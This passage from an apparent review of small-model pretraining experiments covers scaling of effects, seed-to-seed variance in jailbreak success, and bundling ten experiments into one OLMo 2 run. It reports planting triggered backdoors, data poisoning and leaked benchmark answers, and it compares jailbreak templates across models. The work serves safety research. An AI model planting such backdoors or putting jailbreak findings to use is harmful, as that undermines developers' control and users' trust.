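A small model may lack the ability that a researcher wants to remove or protect. Bordt and Pawelczyk mixed synthetic school mathematics problems into 0.09% of the training text and trained models of four sizes with the same recipe. The models with 546 million parameters or more learned to solve many of the easier problems, but the 179-million-parameter model did poorly even on the simplest ones. A researcher with only the smallest model might have concluded that the added problems had no effect.

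The same limitation affects checks for side effects. After 210 billion tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 27.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 2.4% on the mathematics test GSM8K. The model from Ai2's full run, trained on 19 times as much text, scored 26.9% on MMLU. These MMLU scores are so close to chance that even an intervention that destroyed all the model's general knowledge could hardly lower them.

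*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that multiple-choice tests could not show whether filtering had worked on its smaller models, because even the unfiltered ones were too weak. It used the tests only at 1.8 billion parameters and compared the smaller models by how well they predicted text. Even at 1.8 billion, the models had to train on educational web pages, because those trained on ordinary web text did badly on the relevant benchmarks.

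None of the models in these experiments could plan and carry out a long task with tools, so the experiments provide no evidence about misconduct that depends on that ability.

### How effects change with size

Bordt and Pawelczyk found that most of the effects they measured grew with model size. When they planted the answers to benchmark questions in the training text, larger models gained more from them. Larger models also answered more questions about invented facts. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt worked at every size, down to 179 million parameters.

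The mathematics effect grew and then shrank. In a shorter test, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained three released OLMo 2 models for another 100 steps with the mathematics problems added. Accuracy on the easiest problems rose by 45.4 percentage points for the smallest model, 18.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.6 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model could solve about 80% of these problems before the extra training, so it had little left to gain. Extra text on a subject is likely to matter less when a larger model would learn the subject from ordinary text anyway.

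Two other trends would help defenders or attackers if they continued at larger scale. Token filtering slowed learning more in larger models, which would help defenders, and the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew, which would help attackers. But the largest models in those experiments had 1.8 billion and 13 billion parameters, respectively. Computation grows with the square of model size when models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the main series of models in Souly and colleagues' poisoning study covers about a 470-fold range of computation. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would use 490 times as much computation as their largest model.

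Several other results come from a single model size, so there is no trend to extrapolate. These include Li and colleagues' work on adding toxic text and O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering biothreat text. O'Brien and colleagues name scaling trends for filtering as a subject for future work, and they caution against assuming that results from their side experiments on 1.7-billion-parameter models would carry over to large, state-of-the-art models.

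### How much two runs differ

Random variation between training runs also affects how a model behaves. Chang and colleagues measured this with DataDecide, a public suite that has three one-billion-parameter models for each of 25 pretraining corpora, differing only in their seed. They gave every model the same safety post-training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 harmful requests written as jailbreaks and recorded how often each prompt got past the model's refusals.

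To compare two models, they calculated the correlation r between the two sets of rates. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how well each model's results agree between one half of its answers and the other, adjusted to the full 20. In the table, a prompt "reliably" breaks a model if the model fails to refuse at least nine times in ten.

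| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably break one and also the other | Leads of 10–20 points between two attacks that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

The jailbreak template that worked best on one model, out of 91, was still the best in 67% of pairs after new post-training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data. Changing the data as well added much less difference than the new pretraining run did. An evaluator's finding about which attack works best on a released model may therefore apply only to that copy.

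Fixing the seed does not remove the variation. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with the same seed, data, code and starting weights. The three models correlated with one another at 0.844 on average, barely above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Small differences in how processors carry out the calculations were apparently enough to produce different weaknesses. So an outsider with all of a model's data and code could retrain it and still get a model that fails on different jailbreaks, unless the arithmetic is made exactly repeatable, as Donaghy and colleagues did for OPEN-1B.

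The training corpus accounted for the largest estimated share of the variation between models in how often they complied overall, about 49%, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain (the range for the corpus is 12% to 70%). Comparing two corpora using one model each reversed the order given by their six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. A single model's compliance rate estimated the rate for its corpus with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about the same as the spread between corpora. Using three pretraining runs reduced the error to 1.99 points.

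By this measure, researchers who train one model on each of two datasets cannot conclude much from a gap of a few points in refusal rates. A larger gap is stronger evidence. The variation between runs may also be smaller for other measurements. Bordt and Pawelczyk interpret *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, as evidence that pretraining is surprisingly stable when the starting weights and the order of the text change. That study evaluated base models, which had not been trained to refuse. Two runs can have nearly the same average score and still fail on different questions.

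Chang and colleagues' main judge, WildGuard, missed many refusals. It put average compliance at 52.8%, which their audit of its labels lowered to 27.8%. The gap between runs still appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, and in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. Nobody has repeated the comparison in large models, which would take a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each.

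### Ten experiments in one run

To get more results from each run, Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo 2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters despite its name, with ten experiments mixed into the training text. The experiments changed 3.7 billion of the 210 billion tokens, or 1.8%. The researchers kept Ai2's starting weights and text order, so an early checkpoint of Ai2's model could serve as the reference once they gave it the same brief final phase of training.

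The run took 15 days on eight processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. Ten separate runs would have taken 28,800 processor-hours. The saving is somewhat smaller if we count only experiments with published results, since two of the ten only planted text for later research.

Five experiments repeated earlier work, and Bordt and Pawelczyk report that all five succeeded:

- **Poisoning.** Using code from Zhang and colleagues, they planted a backdoor that repeats the prompt in 0.1% of the text and one that produces gibberish in 0.01%, each with its own trigger. Both worked, and without a trigger the model behaved much like the reference. They tested only the base model, so they did not repeat the finding that such backdoors survive post-training.
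- **Leaked test questions.** Accuracy on benchmark questions rose by about one point when the questions and answers appeared four times in training, and by 19 points when they appeared 144 times. Much of the effect faded if the model met them early.
- **Texts that the model never saw.** They removed every exact copy of 1,000 passages that the reference model had memorised. The new model still completed 74.4% of them word for word. Many memorised passages were software licences and other standard wording, which probably survive in near-copies, so deleting exact copies may not stop a model from reproducing a text.
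- **Planted secrets.** Rare tokens attached to conversations were the easiest to detect afterwards, and repeating the conversations made them easier still.
- **Forgetting.** The model's improvement on a single batch of text was largest soon after it saw the batch, and most of it then disappeared.

One of the new experiments adjusted the training text during the run. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured how well the model knew four invented texts and changed how many paraphrases of them it added. By the end, the model correctly answered 25% of specific questions about the texts. Each text took up roughly 0.003% of the training tokens, though GPT-4.1 nano wrote the paraphrases, and natural text might have taught the model more efficiently.

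### Checking that the experiments do not interfere

Combining experiments is valid only if each gives the same result it would have given alone. For experiment i with outcome Yᵢ, Bordt and Pawelczyk require that

Yᵢ (with i alone) and Yᵢ (with i and any of the others)

have the same distribution. Testing this directly would require the separate runs they wanted to avoid, so they tested it on a short continuation of training instead. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, replaced about 1% of its next 100 steps of text with material from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They did this for each experiment in turn and then with all the material together.

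To check that the method could detect interference, they tried it on ten benchmarks they expected to affect each other. Training on the answers to one science test, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effect of any of their own experiments on another, either in the 1.5-billion-parameter model or in OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The combined run also did little general harm, with 55.15% accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, against 55.51% for the reference.

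This is good evidence against strong interference but weaker evidence against small effects. Bordt and Pawelczyk counted a change as significant only if it exceeded the range of scores they had seen during 2,000 steps of ordinary training. Training for only 100 steps may also miss effects that build up slowly. The method could not be used for the experiment on missing passages, because removing text for 100 steps does not make a model forget text it was already trained on.

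Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against sharing a training run between experiments that change a large part of the data or aim at similar behaviours. Li and colleagues' mixtures were up to about a fifth 4chan text, and O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of the documents, so either change would probably affect the other experiments in a shared run. Backdoors, planted secrets and invented biographies for unlearning suit a shared run much better. Researchers can also compare planted items with held-out ones inside the same model, so that the run's peculiarities affect both.

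### Open data written by undisclosed models

Even with many large runs, researchers could trace a fully open model's behaviour only as far back as its published training text, and other models wrote much of that text. In Olmo 3's post-training data, Qwen 3 32B wrote many of the preferred answers, GPT-4.1 ranked others, and DeepSeek R1 answered the Think models' safety prompts. Alibaba and DeepSeek released their models' weights but not the training data, and OpenAI released neither for GPT-4.1.

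An outsider can search this post-training data, count how often Qwen's answers comply with a harmful request, delete those that do and train again. Xiao and Aranguri did something similar when they removed all pairs containing answers from particular source models. Retraining would show how Qwen's answers affected Olmo, but not why Qwen gave them, because the explanation lies in data that Alibaba has not published. If a bias in Olmo 3 came from Qwen, Dolma 3 would contain no trace of it.

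Repeating the work is also harder when a model did the ranking. Anyone can rerun Qwen or R1 from the released weights, but OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4.1. Researchers who need new rankings in the same style would then have to use another judge, which could cause some of the difference in their results.

The problem affects studies of base models much less. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the usual instruction tuning, although a Llama model helped to label the documents for their filter. The problem is harder to avoid in studies of refusals. Chang and colleagues describe their models as built from public parts alone, but their preference data came from OLMo 2, and other models wrote and graded the answers in it. To check whether their result depended on the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning, they replaced those examples with data from other public collections. The gap between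 models that shared a pretraining run and models that did not went from 0.175 to 0.178. They did not change the preference data, so its influence is untested.

### Should frontier developers act on small experiments?

Developers already use small experiments to choose pretraining data. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe such trials as increasingly common, and Soldaini and colleagues chose Dolma's filters that way. It would be odd to ignore the same kind of evidence when the question is safety. There is also little public evidence from larger models. O'Brien and colleagues report that several frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but that none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

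Small models are also the only ones that researchers can afford to train many times. A company that has trained a very large model once cannot tell from that run which of the model's weaknesses would reappear in a second. Chang and colleagues could tell because their runs were cheap enough to repeat.

Small experiments are least reliable when a developer wants to copy a number from them. The shrinking mathematics effect shows that an estimate from a small model can have the right direction but be far off in size. Li and colleagues' best result came at 10% 4chan text in one small model family, and a developer who applied that share to a model hundreds of times larger would be guessing. Large models also go through longer post-training and often have filters on their inputs and outputs, which may hide a difference in the pretraining data or make it irrelevant.

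Interventions that remove a narrow field of knowledge are better supported than those that shape a model's general behavior, because researchers have measured their effects at more model sizes, though mostly with medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject. Before using an intervention that shapes behavior in a full training run, a developer could repeat the experiment at three or four sizes with several seeds to see whether the effect holds.

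Developers could also put experiments into their largest runs. Planted facts or harmless backdoors need only a tiny share of the training text, and in Bordt and Pawelczyk's run ten experiments together hardly changed the model's general ability. They cite Apertus as a pretraining run that included controlled experiments, but found few others, and suspect this is because developers worry about disrupting training.
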